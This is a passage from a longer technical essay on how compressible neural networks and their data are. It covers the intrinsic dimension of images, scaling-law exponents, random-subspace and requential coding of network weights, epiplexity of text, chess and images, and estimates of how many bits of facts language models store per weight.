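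The ImageNet figure is less certain. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, found that estimates from neighbouring points are fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually too low beyond that. The method also misses fine detail, such as the faint sensor noise that varies separately in every pixel, because the nearest neighbour of a photograph in these collections is normally a visibly different photograph. Even if the true figure for ImageNet were several times higher, it would still be tiny compared with 150,528.

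The dimension also matters for learning. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of basenjis and beagles with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers and trained the same type of network to tell the breeds apart. The more free numbers there were, the more examples the network needed to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the dimension fixed, had almost no effect on the number of examples needed.

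### From dimension to network size

Sharma and Kaplan used the dimension to predict how fast a network's loss should fall as the network grows. They assume that the network divides the surface into small cells and fits a simple formula in each one:

1. Cutting a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into cells of width w gives N = w^(−d) cells. Each cell needs its own stored numbers, so N also stands for the number of weights.
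2. A network of ReLU neurons computes a linear function within each cell. A smooth function departs from its best linear approximation by an amount proportional to w².
3. The loss depends on the square of this departure, so it is proportional to w⁴.
4. Since w = N^(−1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

The loss here means the part that a better model could remove. The formula gives very different results for a low and a high dimension:

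| Dimension | Exponent 4/d | Weights needed to halve the loss | Weights needed to halve the cell width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 times as many | 256 times as many |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1,024 times as many | about 1.1 trillion times as many |

To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. The measured dimension agreed closely with the one implied by the fall in loss. The formula also fitted simple image networks on CIFAR-10, although those networks had begun to memorise their training images, which makes the comparison less reliable. It did not fit language models, whose loss falls with an exponent of about 0.076. That exponent implies 53 dimensions, but the measured dimension was above 90. The measured dimension can exceed the implied one because the formula describes functions with no further structure, and functions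 with more structure can be easier to learn.

Pope's estimates cannot be put directly into this formula because they measure the dimension of the images, while Sharma and Kaplan measured dimension in a network's last hidden layer. They assumed that the network keeps only the features that matter for its task. They cite earlier work that found about 8 dimensions for CIFAR-10 in strong classifiers, fewer than in the images.

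The derivation also shows why few dimensions do not guarantee a short description. Suppose ImageNet has only 26 dimensions, the lowest estimate, and a network needs just ten cells along each. That makes 10^26 cells, far more than any computer could store. If the correct output in each cell were unrelated to the others, no description shorter than the full table could specify them all. The number of cells grows exponentially with dimension, as in Rao's bound for explanations. Real image networks have only millions of weights and still work, so the functions they learn must have some structure besides low dimension.

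In one experiment, Sharma and Kaplan added up the outputs of three separate teacher networks with three inputs each. The combined function varies in nine dimensions, but the loss of the networks trained to imitate it fell about as fast as it would for a three-dimensional function. Apparently these networks learned each part separately and added the results, so no part of the computation had to cover all nine dimensions.

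### Functions made of small pieces

Tomaso Poggio, who studies the theory of learning at MIT, considers this kind of structure the main reason deep networks work. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, calls a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from smaller functions that each depend on at most k variables, where k stays fixed however many inputs the whole function has. Finding the largest of 1,000 numbers is an example, because a knockout tournament does it with 999 comparisons of two numbers each.

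Let n be the number of inputs, ε the permitted error and r a measure of how smooth the function is. Standard methods for approximating a general function need a number of parameters proportional to

ε^(−n/r)

whereas a deep network whose connections match the small pieces needs a number proportional to

ε^(−k/r)

In Poggio's example, with 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and r = 1, the general method needs about 10^1000 parameters. With two-input pieces, the second formula gives about 100 parameters per piece, or roughly 100,000 for the whole tournament. The true number would be somewhat higher because errors build up from one round to the next.

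Images plausibly have this structure. Whether there is an edge at some point depends on a few neighbouring pixels, a corner depends on a few edges, and a wheel depends on a few curves. Convolutional networks, for many years the standard design for images, are built this way. Each neuron receives input from a small patch, and neurons at different positions share the same weights.

But compositional sparsity is too common to show that natural data are simple. Poggio argues that every function a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time has this property, because the steps of the computation are the small pieces. Running rule 30 for 48 steps is one such function, and the transformers learned nothing from it. Poggio claims that such functions can be learned, but only from data that show the small dependencies, and a row 48 steps later does not show them.

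The theory also limits how many inputs each piece has, but not how many different pieces there are. A function with a billion unrelated two-input pieces would be compositionally sparse and still need a very long description. The pessimists could accept everything Poggio proves and still argue that recognising thousands of kinds of object takes an enormous number of different pieces. Finding out how many it takes requires experiments on compressing real networks.

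### How small an image classifier can be

Engineers have made image networks smaller for decades. Pruning, which dates from around 1990, removes the weights that contribute least. Distillation trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Lillicrap and Kording concluded from such work that ImageNet networks "cannot readily be compressed" below about 100,000 free parameters.

One of the works they cite used a different method. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, started with D random weights, θ₀, and allowed training to change them only along d random directions:

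θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here P is a fixed table of random directions, and z holds the d coordinates that training adjusts. A random number generator can recreate θ₀ and P from a short seed, so the seed and the d coordinates describe the whole trained network. Li and colleagues increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one. They also call this d an intrinsic dimension, but it counts directions among the weights rather than directions in which the images vary.

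| Task and network | Weights | Coordinates needed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet, convolutional | 1,248,424 | more than 500,000 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

The number of coordinates depended on the task much more than on the size of the network. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the number of coordinates by a factor of only 1.33. The largest of these networks needed about 750 coordinates for the true labels and 190,000 to memorise random ones. Both cases used the same images, so the difference comes from the pattern in the true labels.

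Li and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way. The convolutional network then needed 1,400 coordinates instead of 290, while the fully connected network still needed 750. This fits the idea of small pieces, since a network that works on local patches has an advantage only if neighbouring pixels are related.

These numbers are for a low standard of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 2,900 coordinates gave just over 50% accuracy. When Li and colleagues required the performance of a well-tuned network, the number of coordinates needed could rise almost to the number of weights.

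The method can also greatly overstate the description length a task requires. A plain list of 50,000 random digit labels takes about 166,000 bits, but the method's 190,000 coordinates, at 32 bits each, take about 6 million. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) reports that the result depends on the training method and the error tolerance, and that pruned networks often need fewer parameters after further training. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) reports that choosing the directions from an ordinary training run reduced their number about tenfold, with almost no loss of accuracy. This doesn't make the description a tenth as long, however, because a seed can't recreate directions that depend on the data. Each direction would have to be stored, and it has as many entries as the network has weights.

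Results on simple images are much better than they were in 2018. *Kilobyte Models* (Dhayalkar, 2026) stores a network as a seed and 4,096 coordinates, each rounded to 4 bits, in a file of about 2 kilobytes. The file recreates a network of 105,866 weights that classifies 98.6% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.0% for the same network trained normally. On small pictures of clothing, accuracy falls from 91.1% to 89.1%. The file is less than a tenth the size of a list of the labels for MNIST's 60,000 training digits, which would take about 25 kilobytes, and the network also works on new digits. Nobody can read the file, even though it is only about as long as a page of text, because each coordinate shifts nearly all the weights.

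ImageNet is harder. Lillicrap and Kording's 100,000 parameters take up 400 kilobytes at 32 bits each. They mention one possible exception, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which reports a compressed size of roughly 300 kilobytes. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues combined random directions with rounding and reached about 46 kilobytes in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022).

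The 46-kilobyte network classified images poorly. Lotfi and colleagues wanted short descriptions because a network with a short description cannot do much worse on new images than on its training images. They could guarantee an error rate of at most 93.5% on new images, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. By the standard formula, this limit is at most about 32 percentage points above the training error for a 46-kilobyte description fitted to ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, so the network must have mislabelled roughly 60% or more of those images.

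A fairer test is to measure accuracy at many sizes. Thrash, Abbasi and colleagues (2024), in *MCNC*, did this for a small vision transformer trained on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Their method replaces the flat space of random directions with a curved one, which they compare to winding a string around a ball so that it passes close to every point. They also tested pruning at the same sizes:

| Size relative to the full network | Accuracy, curved random space | Accuracy, best pruning method tested |
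|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 81.6% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 67.2% |
| 5% | 69.1% | 55.0% |
| 2% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| 1% | 52.9% | 30.6% |

These results measure the trade-off between length and error that Lillicrap and Kording described without data, and they partly support both sides. At 1% of full size, the network reaches 53% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing, so much of the skill has a short description. But accuracy keeps rising up to full size, as one would expect from their remark about heavy tails. The full network has about 5.5 million weights, so the 2% version has about 110,000 parameters, close to their figure, and it loses 22 percentage points of accuracy on a task with only a tenth of the usual classes.

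None of these results gives an ImageNet network close to full accuracy with fewer than 100,000 parameters, so the figure has held up fairly well as a description of what these methods can do. It is weaker evidence for pessimism, because it is only an upper limit on the shortest description. Also, 400 kilobytes is less than half the length of a long novel, so length doesn't explain why these networks are unreadable.

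### Why random pixels do not make a model longer

A network that generates ImageNet photographs has to predict about 1.2 million bits per photograph before compression, compared with about 10 bits for a network that labels them. But a network cannot learn most of the information in the pixels.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of up to 160 million weights to predict the pictures in CIFAR-5M, a large dataset in the style of CIFAR-10. They divided the total information in the pictures into epiplexity, the length of the learned model, and the part that still looked random. More than 99% looked random, mainly the exact values of individual pixels. The pictures had less epiplexity than the chess games or web text but contained more information in total.

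Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, show with an explicit code why the random part adds nothing to a model's length. Their method trains a "student" network on samples that the student itself generates, and a "teacher" network selects which samples to use. Anyone who has the student's starting point and the record of these selections can repeat the training and recover the final network. The cost of each selection in bits is approximately

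KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log₂ Q(x)/P(x)]

where Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to sample x.

Suppose that a pixel could have any of 16 shades and nothing in the rest of the picture helps to predict which. Once both networks give each shade a probability of 1/16, the ratio Q/P is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pixel adds nothing to the record. Storing the actual shade would take 4 bits. Suppose instead that the teacher has learned that only eight of the shades are possible in shadow. It gives each of those a probability of 1/8, so the ratio is 2 and the pixel adds log₂(2) = 1 bit until the student has learned the same thing. The record therefore grows when the teacher has learned something that the student hasn't, and a billion more unpredictable pixels would hardly lengthen it.

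Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a network with 100 million weights, trained on two billion pixels of CIFAR-5M. The method encoded the network in well under 4 bits per weight, or less than 50 megabytes. An older method that records the training pictures themselves needed more than 32 bits per weight, which is longer than storing the network directly. Nearly all of the older method's code came from pixels the network never learned to predict.

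The six million pictures in CIFAR-5M are synthetic, however. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) explains that they come from a generative network trained on CIFAR-10. They are close to the originals but not identical. A classifier trained on 50,000 of them correctly labels 91.2% of real CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 96.8% for one trained on the same number of real photographs. A computer produced all of the apparent randomness, so the generative network and its random seeds would reproduce the whole set exactly. The 99% therefore describes what networks of this kind can predict with limited computation.

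The amount of structure also depends on how the images are encoded. Finzi and colleagues estimated from published training results that images have much higher epiplexity when a learned vocabulary of visual elements replaces the raw pixels. They think this encoding lets a network focus on the images' content.

The difference between labelling and generating also limits what we can infer about the world from small classifiers. The 2,900 coordinates used to label CIFAR-10 photographs with just over 50% accuracy take about 12 kilobytes, while the known code for the generator of similar pictures takes megabytes. Li and colleagues suggest that the information needed for labelling may stop growing even as a dataset becomes very large, whereas the information needed to represent the data keeps growing. An ImageNet classifier needs only enough information about balloons to distinguish them from 999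 other classes. It doesn't need most of the facts about balloons that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind when they called the world incompressible.

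## The shortest known descriptions of language models

Any fact about balloons may help a language model predict how a sentence continues, whereas an image classifier can ignore most of them. So if the complexity of the world forces any trained models to have long descriptions, language models should be among them.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. People usually state a model's size as its number of weights. That number sets an upper limit on how much information the model contains, and recent encoding methods have lowered the limit considerably.

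### Why stored weights and stored text are both too long

A model with 100 million weights takes up 400 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. Engineers routinely round the weights after training, which they call quantization. The best methods use 4 bits per weight or less, which reduces the model to 50 megabytes or less with little loss of accuracy.

Rounding uses the same number of bits for every weight, whether or not training stored any information in it. Qiu and colleagues consider a network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few examples. Its shortest description is tiny, because repeating that brief training would recover the weights. But a file of its rounded weights would still be very large, because few of the weights are zero and rounding needs at least one bit for each. At that minimum, the file would take 125 megabytes for every billion weights.

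The alternative is to encode the training instead of the weights. In prequential coding, which the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of training text with the help of the network's own predictions, so that likely text takes few bits. The receiver decodes the batch, both of them train their networks on it, and they move on to the next batch. At the end the receiver has the trained network. If P_t is the network after t batches and X_t is the next batch, the whole message takes

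L = sum over t of log₂ 1/P_t(X_t)

bits, however many weights the network has. Unfortunately the receiver also ends up with an exact copy of the training text, and most of the bits pay for that. A widely used fit to the losses of language models puts the unpredictable part of text at about 2.4 bits per token. At that rate, two billion tokens cost about 600 megabytes in noise alone, which is more than the 100 million weights take up at full precision.

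The message also wastes bits because, at every step, it uses extra bits to cover the whole gap between the network's predictions and the true probabilities, although the network learns only a little from each batch. Early in training, these extra bits include information that the receiver's network cannot yet absorb.

Researchers often subtract the noise afterwards, by taking the length of the prequential message and deducting the length of the same text encoded with the finished network. The difference is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. It is easy to compute from any training run, but it isn't a real code, because nobody can reconstruct the network from the difference between two lengths. Both lengths are also only upper limits on the true ones, so their difference need not be a limit on anything. Finzi and colleagues found that this estimate is typically several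 times longer than the requential code, although the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

### Requential coding step by step

Requential coding, which gave the short code for the image generator, avoids both kinds of waste. In detail, it works like this:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on a student network's starting weights, the training rule, the batch size and the seed of a random number generator.
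2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. Because the seed is shared, both sides can produce the same list.
3. The sender also has a teacher network, which has trained on real text. An acceptance rule picks one candidate in such a way that the accepted batches follow the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.
4. The sender transmits the number of the accepted candidate.
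5. Both sides train the student on that batch and return to step 2.

The receiver never needs the teacher or any of the real text. If Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's, the average message for one batch takes at most

KL(Q‖P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21 bits

where KL(Q‖P) has the same meaning as it had for pixels. Adding this up over all batches gives the length of the code.

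Suppose that a sentence begins "The balloon was" and that only four words can follow: red, blue, green and white. The student gives each of them a probability of 1/4. The teacher has learned that red is more common and gives it 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. The simplest acceptance rule takes every proposal of "red" and one in three of the other proposals. A quarter of all proposals are then accepted as red and another quarter (3/4 × 1/3) as other colours, so half of the accepted words are red, as the teacher's probabilities require. The difference between the two networks is

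KL(Q‖P) = 1/2 · log₂(2) + 3 · 1/6 · log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.21 bits

Encoding an actual word with the student's predictions would take 2 bits.

For a single word, the simple rule gives no real saving, because the number of the accepted proposal also takes about 2 bits. To save bits, the sender must cover a large batch in one message and use a more efficient rule. For 500,000 independent words like this one, the first term of the formula comes to about 104,000 bits and the other two add only 39, while prequential coding would need a million bits.

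However, the sender has to try roughly 2^KL candidates to find the right one, and 2^104,000 is far more than any computer could try. Splitting the batch into blocks of 50 words reduces the search to about 1,300 candidates per block, but each block then takes up to about 23 bits instead of 10, which raises the total to about 226,000 bits.

Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the length of the code without producing it. They draw each batch directly from the teacher, train the student on it and add up the differences between the two networks. This takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They prove that the actual code's length would be close to the calculated length.

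The choice of teacher affects the length of the description. Every message is long if the teacher is far ahead of the student, but the student learns nothing from a teacher at its own level. In these experiments the teacher has the same design as the student and learns from real text slightly ahead of it. Averaging the teacher's recent weights removes random fluctuations that would otherwise lengthen the messages. Occasionally, the teacher restarts as a copy of the student and trains on real text until it predicts as well as before. It then usually differs less from the student, so later messages are shorter.

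### Fewer bits in larger models

Qiu and colleagues trained models with about 100 million weights on two billion tokens from each of two collections of web pages, OpenWebText and FineWeb. These are the sizes of the resulting descriptions:

| Description | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights at 32 bits each | 400 megabytes |
| Weights at 4 bits each, assuming no loss of accuracy | 50 megabytes |
| Prequential code | More than 400 megabytes |
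| Requential code | Less than 50 megabytes |

The shortest known descriptions were well under 50 megabytes for OpenWebText, where each token is a single character, and closer to that size for FineWeb, where tokens are words and pieces of words.

They then varied the number of weights, up to 247 million on OpenWebText and a billion on FineWeb. As the number of weights grew about a hundredfold, the code for a model that matched the smallest one's loss kept getting shorter. When two, four or eight networks of 77 million weights each learned from the same messages and averaged their predictions, the group also reached a single network's final loss with a shorter code, despite having up to eight times as many weights.

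This is because large networks learn more from each token, so they need less instruction to reach a given level of performance. Part of the gain comes from extra computation, since the receiver has to train a larger network to decode the message. This trades time for length, as in the cellular automata, where someone with more time could use a shorter table. Qiu and colleagues think small models could plausibly be compressed further if the decoder also spent more computation on them.

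Developers usually train larger models on more text. Training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, and researchers call models trained in this proportion compute-optimal. The requential code for such a model is close to 1 bit per weight, or about a twentieth of a bit per training token. Among all but the smallest models, the number of bits per weight falls as a power law with model size, so each tenfold increase in the number of weights reduces it by the same percentage. The total code length still rises, but more slowly than the number of weights.

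These results count against the idea that a bigger network is a correspondingly bigger record of the world. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the record is long. At 1 bit per weight, a model with a billion weights takes 125 megabytes, as much as 125 long novels, and the largest models are far bigger. The code is also unreadable to people, since it is a list of numbers that specify which random samples to accept.

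### What a short code guarantees

A short code also limits how much a model can owe to memorisation. There are few short codes, so it is unlikely that any of them describes a model that fits its training text much better than new text by luck. With a probability of 99%, the following holds for a slightly smoothed version of the model:

loss on new text ≤ loss on training text + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

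Here V is the number of different tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is essentially the length of the code divided by the number of training tokens. Loss and C are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Qiu and colleagues applied this to character-level models of OpenWebText. For a compute-optimal model with 247 million weights, the loss on new text was guaranteed to exceed the loss on training text by at most 0.26 nats per character. The formula gives a gap that small only if the code takes less than half a bit per weight. With the data fixed at two billion characters, increasing the number of weights from 1.7 million to 247 million lowered the guaranteed limit on the loss on new text from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character. A code with 4 bits per weight could not have shown this improvement, because its length grows with every added weight.

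The same calculation detects memorisation when a model sees its data repeatedly. In one experiment, a model trained on the same 100 million tokens many times. Its training loss kept falling, but its code grew faster than the loss fell, and the best guarantee came after about one pass. A model trained repeatedly on a small collection evidently stores the details of that collection. So a network's description can be long because of how people trained it, as was also true of the networks that memorised sums.

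### Limits of the code

A requential code describes the student, so describing an existing model means using it as the teacher and training a student to imitate it. The student will differ from the original to some extent. The method also needs a whole training run, whereas rounding works directly on a file of finished weights.

The length is only an upper limit. It counts everything the student learned without deducting what it later forgot, so the code can only grow during training. Qiu and colleagues expect that better sequences of teachers would shorten it substantially. A far shorter description may exist, and Chaitin's theorem implies that nobody could prove that it doesn't.

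The receiver would have to do about as much computation as ordinary training requires before getting any predictions from the code. Epiplexity permits this because its time limit is generous, but most people who ask for a short description of a model want one they can use immediately.

### Text compared with chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare the amount of learnable structure in different kinds of data. Their datasets were text from OpenWebText, chess games from Lichess and images from CIFAR-5M, each with 5 billion tokens. (One figure caption gives 1 billion, but the main text, the appendix and the stated amount of computation all fit 5 billion.) They trained transformers of several sizes on each dataset and looked for the model that gave the shortest two-part code within a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations for training and encoding combined.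 Text had the most learnable structure, followed by chess and then images.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison of text and images with their improved method and added two controls, random strings and strings that repeat a simple pattern. The models were very short for the controls, longer for images and longest for text. The prequential code was about the same length for random strings, images and text.

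The ranking depends on what counts as a token. Finzi and colleagues count each character of text or chess notation, and each grey pixel of a picture, as one token. Five billion characters fill about 5,000 long novels, while five billion pixels make about five million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Encoding the pictures differently could change their rank, and Finzi and colleagues' estimates for images do rise when visual elements replace pixels as tokens. Language still ranks first in those estimates, which extrapolate from published training results to a trillion tokens of each kind of data.

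This is good evidence for a modest form of the pessimists' view. Of the kinds of data that researchers have compared, human text requires the longest models. The extra length also seems to be useful. In an earlier experiment, other researchers trained models with 1.3 billion weights and adjusted the mixture of texts during training to favour the sources on which the loss was falling fastest. Finzi and colleagues estimate that this mixture had a higher epiplexity than the ordinary one. The models trained on it did better on a set of seven tasks and predicted two other collections of text better.

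### How the model grows with the data

To estimate the length of much larger models, Finzi and colleagues start from an empirical scaling law. The loss of a model with N weights, trained on D tokens, is approximately

loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

E is the part that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow. The constants for language come from a 2022 fit by DeepMind researchers, with β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens.

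If computation is unlimited, the model can be so large that the middle term disappears. The length of the model is then the area between the loss curve and its final level, as in the prequential estimate:

S(D) = ∫ [(D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β] du, with u running from 0 to D

which works out to

S(D) = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

in nats. Because 1 − β is less than 1, the length rises more slowly than the amount of data. With the constants for language, the formula gives these values:

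| Size of dataset | Length of the model | Length per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) | 0.090 bits |
| 2 trillion tokens | 148 billion bits (18 gigabytes) | 0.074 bits |

Doubling the data multiplies the length by 2^0.715, or about 1.64, so the length per token falls by 18%. The second trillion tokens add less than the first, but still add 7 gigabytes.

Both sides can use this result. A model learns less and less from each new page of text, so the structure of language is highly repetitive. At a trillion tokens, the model makes up only about 3% of the two-part code, and the rest is unpredictable detail. But the formula also implies that a larger body of text always contains further regularities worth storing, and that their total grows without limit.

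Eleven gigabytes is about ten thousand times the megabyte that Lillicrap and Kording cite for a person's knowledge of language, but less than the 30 gigabytes implied by their estimate for object categories. The comparison is loose because web text covers far more than one person's knowledge. The 11-gigabyte figure is probably too high, since it comes from the prequential estimate, but it applies only to a trillion tokens and extends a curve fitted to smaller training runs.

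The best model is shorter when the compute budget is limited, because some of the structure in the data then takes too much computation to find. Where computation is scarce, the same scaling law implies that epiplexity grows with roughly the 0.19th power of the budget, so ten times the computation would make the best model about 55% longer.

### Deriving the curve from the text itself

The scaling law comes from fitting a curve to measured losses, so it doesn't explain why β has the value it has. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for the growth of data from two properties of the text. The argument has four steps:

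1. Tokens that stand close together are strongly related, and the relation weakens with distance. Across a gap of n tokens, its strength falls roughly as n^(−c).
2. A training set of P tokens shows these relations only with some statistical noise, of a size proportional to 1/√P. A model can therefore detect relations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2c)) tokens.
3. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its final level by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
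4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives a loss that approaches its final level as P^(−γ/(2c)).

On this account, more data helps mainly because it lets the model use text from further back. Cagnetta and colleagues measured c and γ for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Collection | γ | c | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the removable loss |
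|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 136 times as much |

They then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each collection, and the losses fell at about the predicted rate. The predicted range overlapped the measured range at all eight points tested for WikiText, and at up to ten of the first twelve for TinyStories.

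The agreement is impressive for a formula with no adjustable constants, but one of the two measurements depends on trained networks. Cagnetta and colleagues measured c by counting pairs of tokens, but they estimated γ from the losses of trained language models because no text is long enough to count every possible sequence. Several kinds of model gave nearly the same γ, including two that are not transformers, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The experiments looked back only a few tens of tokens, and nobody knows whether the theory holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and process whole books at once. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the tokens within its reach, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

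The exponent plays the same role as β in the formula for epiplexity. If the WikiText exponent applied there, doubling the data would lengthen the model by 81% instead of 64%, and the saving from repetition would be small. The slow weakening of relations across a text would then be one reason language models have to be long.

Another theory of the same curves is that data contain many separate pieces of knowledge, some needed often and most needed rarely, so progress slows as a model learns the rare ones. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite experiments in which networks trained on data with no obvious power law, such as random walks on a graph, still showed power laws. If those experiments are a good guide, the shape of a loss curve reveals less about language than either theory implies.

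All of these accounts make the decline of the loss predictable, and Wolfram suggested that this decline might be a pocket of reducibility in an otherwise irreducible process. Researchers can use two measured numbers to forecast how much a model will improve with more text, but these numbers don't describe anything the model has learned.

### The geometry of word representations

The other possible simple account of language models is geometric. A model's first layer converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If these points lay on a smooth surface with few dimensions, as photographs are thought to do, a few coordinates might describe what the model has stored about each token.

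*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether token embeddings lie on a smooth surface in four models with public weights. It counts the other tokens within a distance r of each token. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, this count grows as r^d, so a graph of log count against log r is a straight line with slope d. A significant change in the slope at some distance is evidence against a smooth surface.

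They also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the surface has some thickness. In that case, the count close to a token reflects all the directions in which the points are scattered, and further out it reflects only the directions of the surface itself. The slope may therefore fall as r increases, but it should never rise.

| Model | Tokens | Not on a smooth surface | Not on a thick surface (short / longer distances) | Median dimension (short / longer distances) |
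|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

All four models contain tokens that do not fit the simple picture, and three contain tokens that do not fit the looser one. Some tokens in this second group are words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "affect" and "monitor". Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause such irregularities.

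The exceptions make up about one token in a thousand, and the test's threshold was also one in a thousand, so chance alone could produce nearly as many without a correction for the number of tests. Robinson and colleagues say that their reported p-values include this correction. The smallest p-value for each model is below one in a million, so at least one exception in each model is very unlikely to be due to chance. The wide variation in the number of dimensions within each model is better evidence against a single smooth surface. At short distances in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have 20 dimensions or fewer around them and another quarter have 531 or more.

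At longer distances, however, the typical number of dimensions is small. It is 14 in GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 coordinates, and between 5 and 11 in the other models, whose embeddings have 4,096. The broad arrangement of words may therefore have few dimensions even though the fine detail is irregular. The estimates at short distances are less trustworthy. For Llemma, even the lower quartile is the full 4,096, which suggests that the estimates were capped at that value.

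This evidence weakens the version of the reply from structure that relies on one smooth surface, but it gives the pessimists little support, because an irregular set of points can have a short description and a function on a smooth surface can need a very long one. The test also covers only the first layer, before the model has combined any words. Some of the irregularity doesn't come from language. Llemma and Mistral use the same set of tokens but differ significantly in which ones are irregular, which Robinson and colleagues attribute to differences in training.

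## Facts and skills inside a language model

A single code length for a whole language model doesn't show how compressible each of its abilities is. The same weights produce the founding year of a university and the sum of two numbers, but only the sum follows from a short rule. The pessimists could therefore be right that a model's facts are incompressible but wrong about its skills. Most of the code would then describe stored facts, and the part that describes reasoning might be much shorter.

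### The cost of an arbitrary fact

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses founding years as an example. If an institution could date from any of about 500 years, picking out the right one takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. General knowledge can lower this figure, but a model still has to store whatever it cannot infer. If the name shows that the institution is a football club, and this narrows the range to 128 years, 7 bits are enough.

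Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such bits fit into a weight. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, trained models on them and estimated how much the models had stored. A program drew most of the details at random from fixed lists:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
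| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| City of work | Fixed by the employer | 0 |

Each person's details take about 47 bits to store. The city of work adds almost nothing to this, because a model that has stored the locations of the 263 employers can derive each person's city from their employer.

Random facts like these set a floor under a model's description length. By the counting argument for random strings, very few of the possible tables of a million such people have a description much shorter than 47 million bits. Anyone with a list of the names and a model that answers every question correctly can reproduce the table. So the model almost certainly has no description much shorter than the table either. This is a statement about probability, so it does not conflict with Chaitin's theorem. (It assumes truly random draws, not the output of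 a generator with a short seed.)

Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of facts per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each lost nothing, so at least three quarters of the bits in the rounded file were not needed for the facts. Rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of facts per weight. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training tokens, the models stored only a twentieth as many useful facts at 100 exposures each as they did without it. Putting a marker, similar to a website's name, in front of every useful passage reduced that loss to a factor of two.

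A founding year takes about 9 bits, so at 2 bits per weight it needs 4 or 5 weights. A billion such facts need 9 billion bits, which is 1.1 gigabytes or 4.5 billion weights. The 11 gigabytes that the scaling law gives for a trillion tokens of text would hold about ten billion such facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Their estimate is rough because they counted the words in those sources but did not measure the facts.

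Requential coding compresses compute-optimal models to about 1 bit per weight. This is compatible with a capacity of 2 bits per weight, because reaching that capacity takes about a thousand exposures to each fact, and probably few facts appear that often during the training of compute-optimal models.

### Recall in models of known size

Bojie Li tested whether real models obey such a limit. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, and 1,311 of them remained after the removal of faulty ones. Typical questions ask when a museum was founded, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li put them to 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, and fitted a line:

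share of correct answers = α · log₁₀(number of weights) + β

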